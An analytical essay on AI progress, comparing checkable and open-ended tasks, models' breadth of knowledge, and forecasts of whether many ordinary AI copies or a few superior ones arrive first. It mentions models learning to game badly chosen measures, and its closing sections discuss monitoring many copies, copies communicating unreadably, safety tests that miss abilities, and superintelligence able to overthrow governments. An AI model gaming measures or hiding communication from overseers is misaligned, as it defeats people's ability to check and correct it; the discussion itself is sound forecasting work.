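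The best evidence for the explanation comes from the Riemann proof, because it allows a comparison within one subject. Claude wrote a correct formal proof, which Lean could check line by line. Alpöge also had Claude write the argument for human readers, and the result ran to more than 250,000 pages that he considered unfit to publish. Its Theorem 1 began by stating that a real number different from ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Claude had the same knowledge of number theory in both cases, but software can check whether a proof is valid and not whether a reader will learn anything from it. FrontierCode fits the same pattern, since its graders require more than code that passes automatic checks.

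Other evidence suggests that being able to check answers is neither enough for AI to succeed nor always necessary. The rank of an elliptic curve is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of the curve's solutions in fractions. Curves of high rank are very hard to find, but a computer can easily confirm a curve and enough independent points on it once someone has found them. Even so, according to Quanta Magazine, the race to find such curves shows the current limits of AI. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* also have definite answers that a program can mark, and the hard part is mostly seeing what is in a picture.

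Claude's suggestion of a chain with √X links is a more interesting exception. Lean could confirm the finished proof, but nobody could have used it in October to find out which approach would succeed. Choosing a promising direction before there is anything to check takes judgement, and Claude seems to have had some here. It may have acquired that judgement from training on problems with checkable answers, in which case such training helps at least a little beyond those problems.

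Reviewing is another partial exception. The readers who used AI models to find problems in Masullo's draft had no automatic checker, because the draft was in ordinary mathematical prose. An expert can confirm a reported gap by reading the passage, but someone first has to find it in hundreds of pages. The advantage was mainly speed, and specialists would presumably have found the same gaps in a few months.

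Science offers no equally clear case of models surpassing the best people. The Co-Scientist hypothesis mentioned earlier only matched one that a laboratory had already worked out, which is evidence of equal quality at greater speed. But that example uses an older model, and experiments can take years to show that a hypothesis is better than any human one.

In strategy, the clearest superhuman play has come in games such as Go, where the final score can be used in training to judge a program's moves. The results of a business or political strategy arrive late and depend heavily on luck, and the strategy cannot be replayed with one decision changed.

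Forecasting falls between open-ended work and work with checkable answers, because it takes judgement but each forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance to another Millennium Prize problem being solved, which shows that even very good human forecasters leave room for improvement. To show better judgement, a model would have to beat them on hundreds of questions, since one surprising event could make a reckless forecaster look wise. The questions would also have to concern events after the model's training, so that it could not have read the answers.

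Writing has no final score, and readers disagree about its quality. Explanations of the Riemann proof would be a good test of whether a model can surpass leading experts at work that no program can grade. Number theorists will spend the next few years trying to explain the proof, and so will newer models. Mathematicians could compare the explanations without knowing who wrote them and choose the ones they think are better.

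## Breadth of knowledge as a separate advantage

Models have had the advantage of breadth for years, but comparing a model with the best expert in one field leaves it out. No number theorist is also a leading chemist, tax lawyer and historian of Scotland, but a language model can answer many questions about all four subjects.

### Where the breadth comes from

Models have broad knowledge because they process so much text in training. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 11 million words a year and 657 million in sixty years, or roughly 0.9 billion tokens. A training set of 30 trillion tokens is about 34,000 times as large, and the same reader would need about two million years to finish it.

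The ratio overstates the difference in knowledge, because web text is repetitive and people learn much more from each page than models do. People also learn by watching, talking and doing. But even if 99.9% of the training text were worthless, the rest would fill 34 reading lifetimes.

### How parameters hold facts

A trained model does not contain a copy of this text. Research reviewed in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) suggests that its feed-forward networks work rather like a lookup table. Some parameters detect a pattern, such as a question about the capital of France, and others then make "Paris" a more likely next token.

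Researchers measure the capacity of this memory in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used controlled sets of facts and found that models can store at most 2 bits per parameter. It estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data, which a model can predict only by memorising it, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

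A museum's founding year takes about 9 bits to store if it could have opened in any of 500 years. Three to five parameters can hold that, not counting those needed to recognise the museum's name. If the same rates hold for much larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters can store 400 to 720 gigabytes. That is 0.10 to 0.17 bits for each of its 33 trillion training tokens. This is far too little to remember the text word for word, so the model mostly keeps what many documents repeat.

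In sparse models, facts seem to be spread across all the experts. Among 41 such models, Li found that total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge, while active parameter count explained 41%. Broad knowledge therefore takes up a lot of memory but doesn't have to slow a copy of the model down much, since the chips read only the active parameters for each token.

### Examinations across many subjects

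The usual test of breadth is an exam that no single person could pass. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Online workers without special training got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical expert-level panel, with a strong candidate for each subject, would get about 90%. OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% in 2024.

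GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) compares specialists with outsiders. People who had or were studying for a PhD in a question's field (biology, physics or chemistry) got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average.

If the three fields counted equally, someone with those scores would average 44% on the whole exam. A model that matched the specialists in each field would beat each of them by about 21 points overall, while knowing no more than they do about their own subjects. Current models do better than that, and the best passed 90% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest questions, in late 2025.

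### Rare facts and invented ones

Exams like these cover textbook material. Li's benchmark goes further, with about 1,300 usable questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest questions require facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution, or an obscure computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work. The newest models tested date from around June 2026.

| Model | All seven levels | Sixth level |
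|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 20.3% |

At the seventh level, the leading models scored about 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. On facts this obscure, a model still does worse than a person who knows the subject, though almost every question would require a different person.

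When a model lacks a fact, it may make one up. In May 2024, GPT-4o had some knowledge of a hacking contest at a Chinese university but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. Developers can train models to say they don't know instead, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. This is probably why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, compared with 73.5% for the older Opus 4.6, so the scores of models trained this way understate their knowledge.

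Facts invented by AI are most dangerous to people working outside their own field, who are least likely to notice them. Using AI for such work is common. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Chin and Richmond, 2026), classified over 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups. Most were generic, such as help with an email. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned tasks traditionally belonging to another occupation, and among customer-service staff the share was 77%.

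Factual knowledge also depends more on model size than reasoning does. Small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones on reasoning tests, but Li found no significant gain in factual knowledge at a given size among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A model ten times as large scored about 16 points higher. Longer reasoning added only 2.3 points on average, though it helped a few models much more. Replacing large models with small ones makes it cheaper to run more copies, but the small models are therefore likely to know less, even when they reason as well.

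### The puzzle of the missing connections

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why models that had memorised almost everything people had written had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice that two causes of the same symptom pointed to a cure. Amodei said he didn't really have an answer, but thought that models had enough knowledge, especially in biology, and were not yet good enough at putting the facts together.

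In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen recalls giving a simpler answer, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them," though by 2025 he was less sure.

Others blamed the way models learn. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer quoted by Simon Willison, pointed out that a model knows all of Shakespeare's works but can't say which it read first. He argued that in this sense it has not read them at all, and that it has room for inspiration only at inference. Nothing in training requires the model to stop and compare a medical paper with an unrelated one it processed weeks earlier.

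The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), suggests that models lack two abilities. They can't learn from experience, and Gwern knows of no person with anterograde amnesia who produced a major new idea. They also think only when given a task, whereas people's minds wander, and people sometimes have an idea while doing something else.

Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" to supply the second ability. Software picks two stored facts at random and asks a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious. A second prompt scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the software adds the best ideas to the store, where they can combine with others. Gwern roughly estimates that this would make a model at most 20 times as expensive to run, since nearly all pairs yield no useful idea.

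Trying every pair would take far more tokens. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, trying them all would take 26 days at OpenAI's 2025 output of 19 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, a billion facts would take about 70,000 years. A useful loop therefore needs some way to pick out promising pairs, and Gwern warns that the most valuable ones may look the least related. The software engineer Sean Goedecke tried to build a similar system with 2025 models and found that simply asking for connections between two ideas worked poorly.

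One reader in a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay doubted that models had produced no insights at all, and thought it more useful to ask whether models could produce and recognise insights as often as human scientists do.

### A connection between geometry and number theory

In May 2026 a model made a connection of the kind Patel had asked about. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a grid that does slightly better and conjectured that, for large n, no arrangement could reach n raised to any fixed power above 1. According to OpenAI (2026), an internal general-purpose model disproved the conjecture. A refinement by the mathematician Will Sawin gives at least n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many values of n.

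Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each is a point in the plane, and two points are one unit apart if their difference has an absolute value of 1. Fractions made from Gaussian integers, such as 3/5 + (4/5)i, provide many such differences. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that provide far more of these differences. To show that suitable systems exist, it used class field theory, which specialists in algebraic number theory knew well but had not expected to matter in plane geometry.

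Nine mathematicians commented on the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet to find it:

- spend a lot of time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed
- think it worth generalising his construction to other number systems
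- know enough class field theory to see that existing results would finish the job

If one good mathematician in ten met each of the four conditions, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet them all. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in a neighbouring area, writes that he lacks the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail.

Wide technical knowledge was only part of the explanation. Bloom also credits the model with superhuman patience, and his second and third conditions concern what a person is willing to try. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, since a counterexample can come from a lucky search. The connection has still proved useful. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove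 a version of another Erdős conjecture.

These events favour Amodei's answer. Earlier models were also trained on texts about class field theory and the unit distance problem, so the main change was probably in skill. Cowen's answer seems partly right too. Quanta Magazine reports that two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They solved some Erdős problems by making them sound easier to the model. Gwern's explanation now looks too strong, since the model needed neither daydreaming nor years of experience to connect the two fields. But OpenAI had given it the problem, so the result doesn't show that a model would find such a connection while working on something else.

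### Ciphers that needed several kinds of expert

The historical ciphers that people solved with AI in autumn 2026 also required several kinds of knowledge. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had solved most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

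One was an 1809 letter to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, about the positions of French and allied troops. The engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, and the model produced a readable text in six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, jobs normally done by different specialists. Church needed to know very little about code-breaking or the period. He told Live Science that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent text that fitted the history.

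Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reports another case, in which Astra decoded a German radio message using a historical keyword, then checked the result by matching its contents to naval records from 1918.

The clearest example of combining knowledge came slightly earlier. In 1653 the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart ended a book with two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* that code-breakers had tried standard methods, such as counting how often each number appears. Claude solved the cipher in 44 minutes. It noticed that the lines came just after 32 numbered passages, and that Urquhart had stressed the number 32. The first number in each line picks out a word in the first passage, the second number a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles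 II, which fits Urquhart's royalist politics.

Claude then solved most of a longer cipher by Urquhart, which used the pages of another book as its key. One decoded word, "sweigh", looked like a mistake until Claude found an old Scots word for power in a dictionary. The task required skill in code-breaking, careful reading of seventeenth-century prose and knowledge of Scots.

But breadth was not the only reason these ciphers were solved so quickly. Church says AI mostly brings persistence, and that historians had left many ciphers alone because they had more important things to do. Jaff thinks the answer to Urquhart's puzzle was simple in hindsight and that Claude just kept looking. A small team of specialists could probably have solved it if anyone had paid them to try. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little related material for AI to use.

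### A committee or a single mind

A model with this much knowledge resembles a committee of specialists, which would make breadth a collective advantage. A real committee could match the model on exams by giving each question to the right member, and it could probably have read Marmont's letter.

Models' reasoning also resembles a discussion in some ways. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems. After controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's answers to contain questions that the model then answered, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. Strengthening an internal feature associated with conversational surprise made a smaller model more accurate. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026)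 concludes from this work that good reasoning is a social process even inside one mind.

The comparison is limited because the same parameters produce all the voices in such a debate. Any knowledge available to one voice is therefore available to the others.

Breadth is arguably a gain in quality because a single train of thought can combine the knowledge. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) provides some evidence of this in Claude. Researchers found a small workspace of internal patterns that holds a few dozen concepts at a time and that many other parts of the network can read. When they replaced "France" with "China" in this workspace, Claude changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match. When they removed its contents, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.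 Claude thus seems to store knowledge widely but combine it in one small shared space, which makes it more like a single mind with a huge memory than a committee.

Breadth matters most when nobody knows which fields a problem involves. A geometer would have had to suspect that class field theory was relevant before asking a number theorist about it, whereas one mind that knows both subjects can notice the connection. Recruiting a specialist from a new field adds to a human group's breadth, but running more copies of a model doesn't, because every copy starts with the same knowledge.

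Breadth is probably best treated as a separate resource that can substitute for number or add to quality. On questions that each belong to one field, a broad model does the work of a committee of specialists. Breadth adds to quality when a model reasons well enough to combine what it knows, which the models of 2023 rarely did. A direct test would give problems that span two fields to one broad model and to a team of equally capable narrow models, each trained in only one of the fields. Both sides would have the same total number of tokens. If the team did as well, the main benefit of breadth would be avoiding communication between models. If the team kept missing connections that the single model found, the case for counting breadth as quality would be much stronger.

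## Whether speed and number arrive before superior quality

There are three main views on the order in which speed, number and superior quality will arrive. The first is that fast, cheap, fairly ordinary copies will be plentiful well before any copy thinks better than the best people. The second is that the first systems of superior quality will cost so much to run that only a few can exist, but those few may already be at work when expert-level copies become common. The third is that the order depends on the field, with quality arriving first where software can check the answers and number arriving first elsewhere.

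### Plentiful copies before brilliant ones

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), a LessWrong post by Lukas Finnveden, argues that number must come first. A larger training run leaves its developer with chips that can run more copies, so anyone who can train a very expensive model can also run many copies of it.

Finnveden then works out the smallest number of copies the world could run of any model it could afford to train. Suppose that the world would run such a model on about a quarter of the AI chips it had in 2023, or 10²¹ operations per second. A small model would be cheap to run, so those chips could run an enormous number of copies. The number is lowest for the largest model that the same chips could train in a year. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that model has about 11 trillion parameters. Finnveden allows four operations per parameter for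 each token, twice the usual figure, because chips reach only about half their peak speed. The chips can then generate:

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 23 million tokens per second

That is nearly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. The number would be much higher if models had to learn from hour-long attempts instead of single tokens. Training a model of the same size would then take thousands of times as much computing, and the chips used for training could run thousands of times as many copies.

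The leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people. If each works 2,000 hours a year, roughly 2,300 are working at any given moment. The models would therefore produce about 10,000 tokens for every second of human work. If numbers can make up for ability, the models' total contribution to AI research would overtake the staff's once a token was worth more than one ten-thousandth of a second of human work. Finnveden concludes that when AI first contributes more than people do, its thinking will be much worse than theirs, token for token. The models would make up the difference by reasoning at length, dividing up tasks, and choosing the best of many solutions. A user who saw only the result might mistake it for the work of one brilliant AI.

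The prediction that AI output would be abundant has come true. Google processes 1.2 billion tokens per second, about 50 times Finnveden's minimum, though that count may include text its models read as well as text they write. Yet leading models still do worse work than the hired freelancer on most Remote Labor Index projects.

Whether numbers can make up for ability is less clear. Finnveden admits in a footnote that the argument depends on their doing so. Otherwise people would keep doing most AI research until the models "get it", and the models would then take over the research and outperform people by a huge margin. Figures from Anthropic fit this alternative fairly well. Patel reports that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. Even if Anthropic's capacity to run agents grew as fast as the world's, at 4.6-fold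 a year, it would only have doubled in six months. Most of the rise must have come from better models, or from staff learning to hand over more of their work.

### A few expensive copies first

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged this view after OpenAI's o3 showed that more test-time compute could produce better answers. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Greenblatt argues that the first system to outperform top experts may do so by using a great deal of compute on every task. Its developer could run only a few copies at that level, though it could run many copies of the same model with less compute per task.

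Greenblatt gives a rough estimate of how few. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. Suppose a top expert costs $300 an hour, the AI costs ten times as much, and it works four hours for each hour a person works:

$15 million ÷ ($300 × 10) × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

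Earlier estimates for the same stage, including Karnofsky's, were in the tens or hundreds of millions of copies. The developer might not run even 20,000, because the chips might be better used to complete more tasks with less computation on each.

The shortage would ease as costs fell. Greenblatt notes that after roughly a year and a half of progress, GPT-4o mini cost about a hundredth as much as GPT-4 and was perhaps as capable overall. That is about a 20-fold improvement a year, and Greenblatt thinks AI doing AI research could speed this up. At a 50-fold rate, the 20,000 would become a million within a year. At the 23-fold growth estimated earlier for copies of a fixed ability, they would become 460,000 after one year and more than 10 million after two.

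By the time expert-level labour becomes abundant, the developer would also have a better model. It could spend as much per task on the new model as it once spent to reach expert level, and get work well beyond any expert's. This is why Greenblatt thinks some superhuman labour may exist by then, though it would be scarce.

One reader replied that a shortage lasting only three months would barely change the strategic outcome. Greenblatt agreed that three months or less was plausible but thought the outcome would still differ, since the same fall in costs would make substantially superhuman systems affordable. Another reader suggested that an AI 10% better than people at slow conceptual thinking might be 1,000% better at work it could do quickly or divide among copies. Greenblatt accepted that such uneven advantages were possible. A count of 20,000 would then be a minimum, because the same system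 would be worth far more people on some tasks.

Finnveden and Greenblatt disagree less than their titles suggest. Much depends on how many tokens a model needs to do an hour of expert-level work when it first becomes able to do it:

| Tokens per hour of expert-level work | Experts that 23 million tokens per second could match |
|---|---|
| 30,000 (a person's verbal thought) | 2.8 million |
| 1 million (the most GPT-5 typically used on software tasks) | 83,000 |
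| 100 million | 830 |

The best models cost roughly three to five times as much per task as a model that scores one point lower on the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at $3.26 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at about $0.74. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 53, at $1.99 with a launch discount and $3.98 without it. The higher cost makes the best models scarcer, but the world's chips could still run tens of millions of copies of Claude Fable 5.

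This evidence counts against extreme scarcity in products companies sell. We can infer less from it about what a developer can do with an enormous budget for one problem. Patel reports that OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, more than 100 times as long as Fable 5.2 spends on an average Intelligence Index task. Few customers would pay for such a long run on ordinary work, so Greenblatt's order may already hold for the hardest problems.

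### An order that depends on the field

Speed, number and superior quality may arrive in different orders in different fields because of how developers train models. The personal blog Wyclif's Dust explains that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, not answers that match what people have written online. It can therefore take a model beyond existing text, but only where answers can be checked. Finnveden also allowed for this variation, and thought it plausible that AI would automate one task at a time instead of combining many weak systems into something like a person.

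AI's record in 2026 fits this view best, since AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but still falls short of professionals in most freelance work. Patel replies to critics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but reaches or passes human level where there are plenty of checkable measures of success.

The order can differ even within one subject. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both can be right, because proving a stated theorem and deciding which theorem is worth stating are different skills, and only the first can be checked automatically.

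AI research matters most here because progress in it would improve AI at everything else. Patel counts it among the fields where results can be checked, because a developer can measure how well a model predicts text it has never processed, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A stricter test would be whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patiently trying one idea after another is more useful to AI companies, which mostly want a method that works, than to mathematicians, who want to understand why something is true.

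Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other subject. If the same is true inside the companies, an AI that excels only at machine learning could do much of the work of making better models.

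Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that somebody has to define the measures first. Models learn to exploit badly chosen measures, and Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into ones that models can't game. Patel replies that general improvements show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. Both proved useful for much more. This is good evidence that narrow research can have broad results, but it doesn't answer Wu's objection, because none of Patel's proposed tests would show whether a model had become a good video editor.

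### How long the gap could last

October 2025 is a reasonable date for AI gaining an advantage in number, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could have run about 7 million digital workers then. Forecasts of when AI will surpass the best people in all areas differ by more than a decade.

Among well-known forecasts, the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters all think the first will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

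Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. Anthropic's scores on an index of many tests rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed in October 2026:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues likewise estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a chance of under 4%. They then use several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

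| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research tasks Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in how much AI helps staff, as they report it | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the earliest dates depend on METR's estimate. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard METR assumed the tests were. At 1.1 times, there would be almost no speed-up to attribute to AI.

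The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for general AI, though the group's median forecasts were somewhat later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but revisions this large suggest that another surprise could move the forecast just as far in either direction.

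Patel now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself by using a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data ever more efficiently. The improvement would have to continue over many factors of ten before running out. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

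Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn anything. Erdil thinks the evidence so far does not justify high confidence in such a long chain of improvements. METR's findings slightly support Kokotajlo's view. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. But finding no obstacles while speed doubled is weak evidence about the next hundredfold improvement.

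Counting from late 2025, AI would have an advantage in number without general superiority for about two years on the AI Futures Project's forecast, up to five on Patel's and about fifteen on Erdil's. Erdil's figure is only roughly comparable, because it is based on when AI automates all work, which is not the same as surpassing the best experts.

Google DeepMind's experience supports caution about the shortest forecasts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to figures from the report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose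 from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Because heavy AI involvement in coding doubled without a significant speed-up in research, writing code was probably not what held the research back.

But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The situation may have changed since the report, or he may have meant that AI helps with many steps without making the whole process much faster. The lab released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a faster release schedule does not necessarily mean faster progress. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it directly addresses the speed of the whole process, while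 Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement.

A sudden rise in scores is not enough to show that AI caused it, which complicates the argument from Anthropic's scores. Google's Argon scored 23 points higher on the Intelligence Index than the company's last model of its class, released over seven months earlier, and matched GPT-6 Astra. Yet Google says AI had not significantly accelerated its research during that period. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the rise in Anthropic's scores, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence.

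### Power and warning

If number comes first, power goes mainly to whoever has the most chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a build-up is hard to hide because governments can track chip sales, power stations and company revenue. If Erdil is right, they would have more than a decade to respond to large numbers of capable but unexceptional AI workers.

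Plentiful, weaker systems should also be easier to supervise. Finnveden expects the individual steps of their reasoning to contain few leaps that a person couldn't have made. But at 240 words a minute, more than 4 million people would have to read without a break to keep up with 23 million tokens per second, so other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring. Developers might also train groups of copies together in ways that led them to communicate in a form nobody could read. Finnveden thinks more dangerous systems would follow soon afterwards, so the easier period would help only if people used it to buy time or make progress on safety.

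If a few highly capable AI copies come first, chip counts will be much less useful as a warning sign. Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents would be twice the combined staff of the leading AI companies. That is too few to replace a country's workforce, but enough to transform AI research or weapons design inside one company. Outsiders might see no sign of this in the company's products, and a safety test limited to a few dollars per task could miss an ability that appears only when a few thousand dollars are spent.

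If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, an ability that costs a thousand times too much for ordinary use today will be affordable in less than three years. If the developer gave it access to the best model, a government could pay for a few very expensive test runs and learn roughly what cheap copies would be able to do by then.

If the order differs by field, AI would become powerful in some fields before others. Unlike winning an election, breaking into a computer network is a checkable task, because the attacker knows at once whether it has worked. Someone who judged AI by its video editing or campaign planning could conclude that superhuman systems were far off when AI research was already close to full automation. On Patel's account, general ability would follow within about a year, which would leave little time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

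*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, estimates a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that he wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

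Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. They warn that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's parameters. A lead in quality is easier to lose to theft than a lead in number, because a thief can copy a model's parameters but not the data centres needed to run millions of copies.
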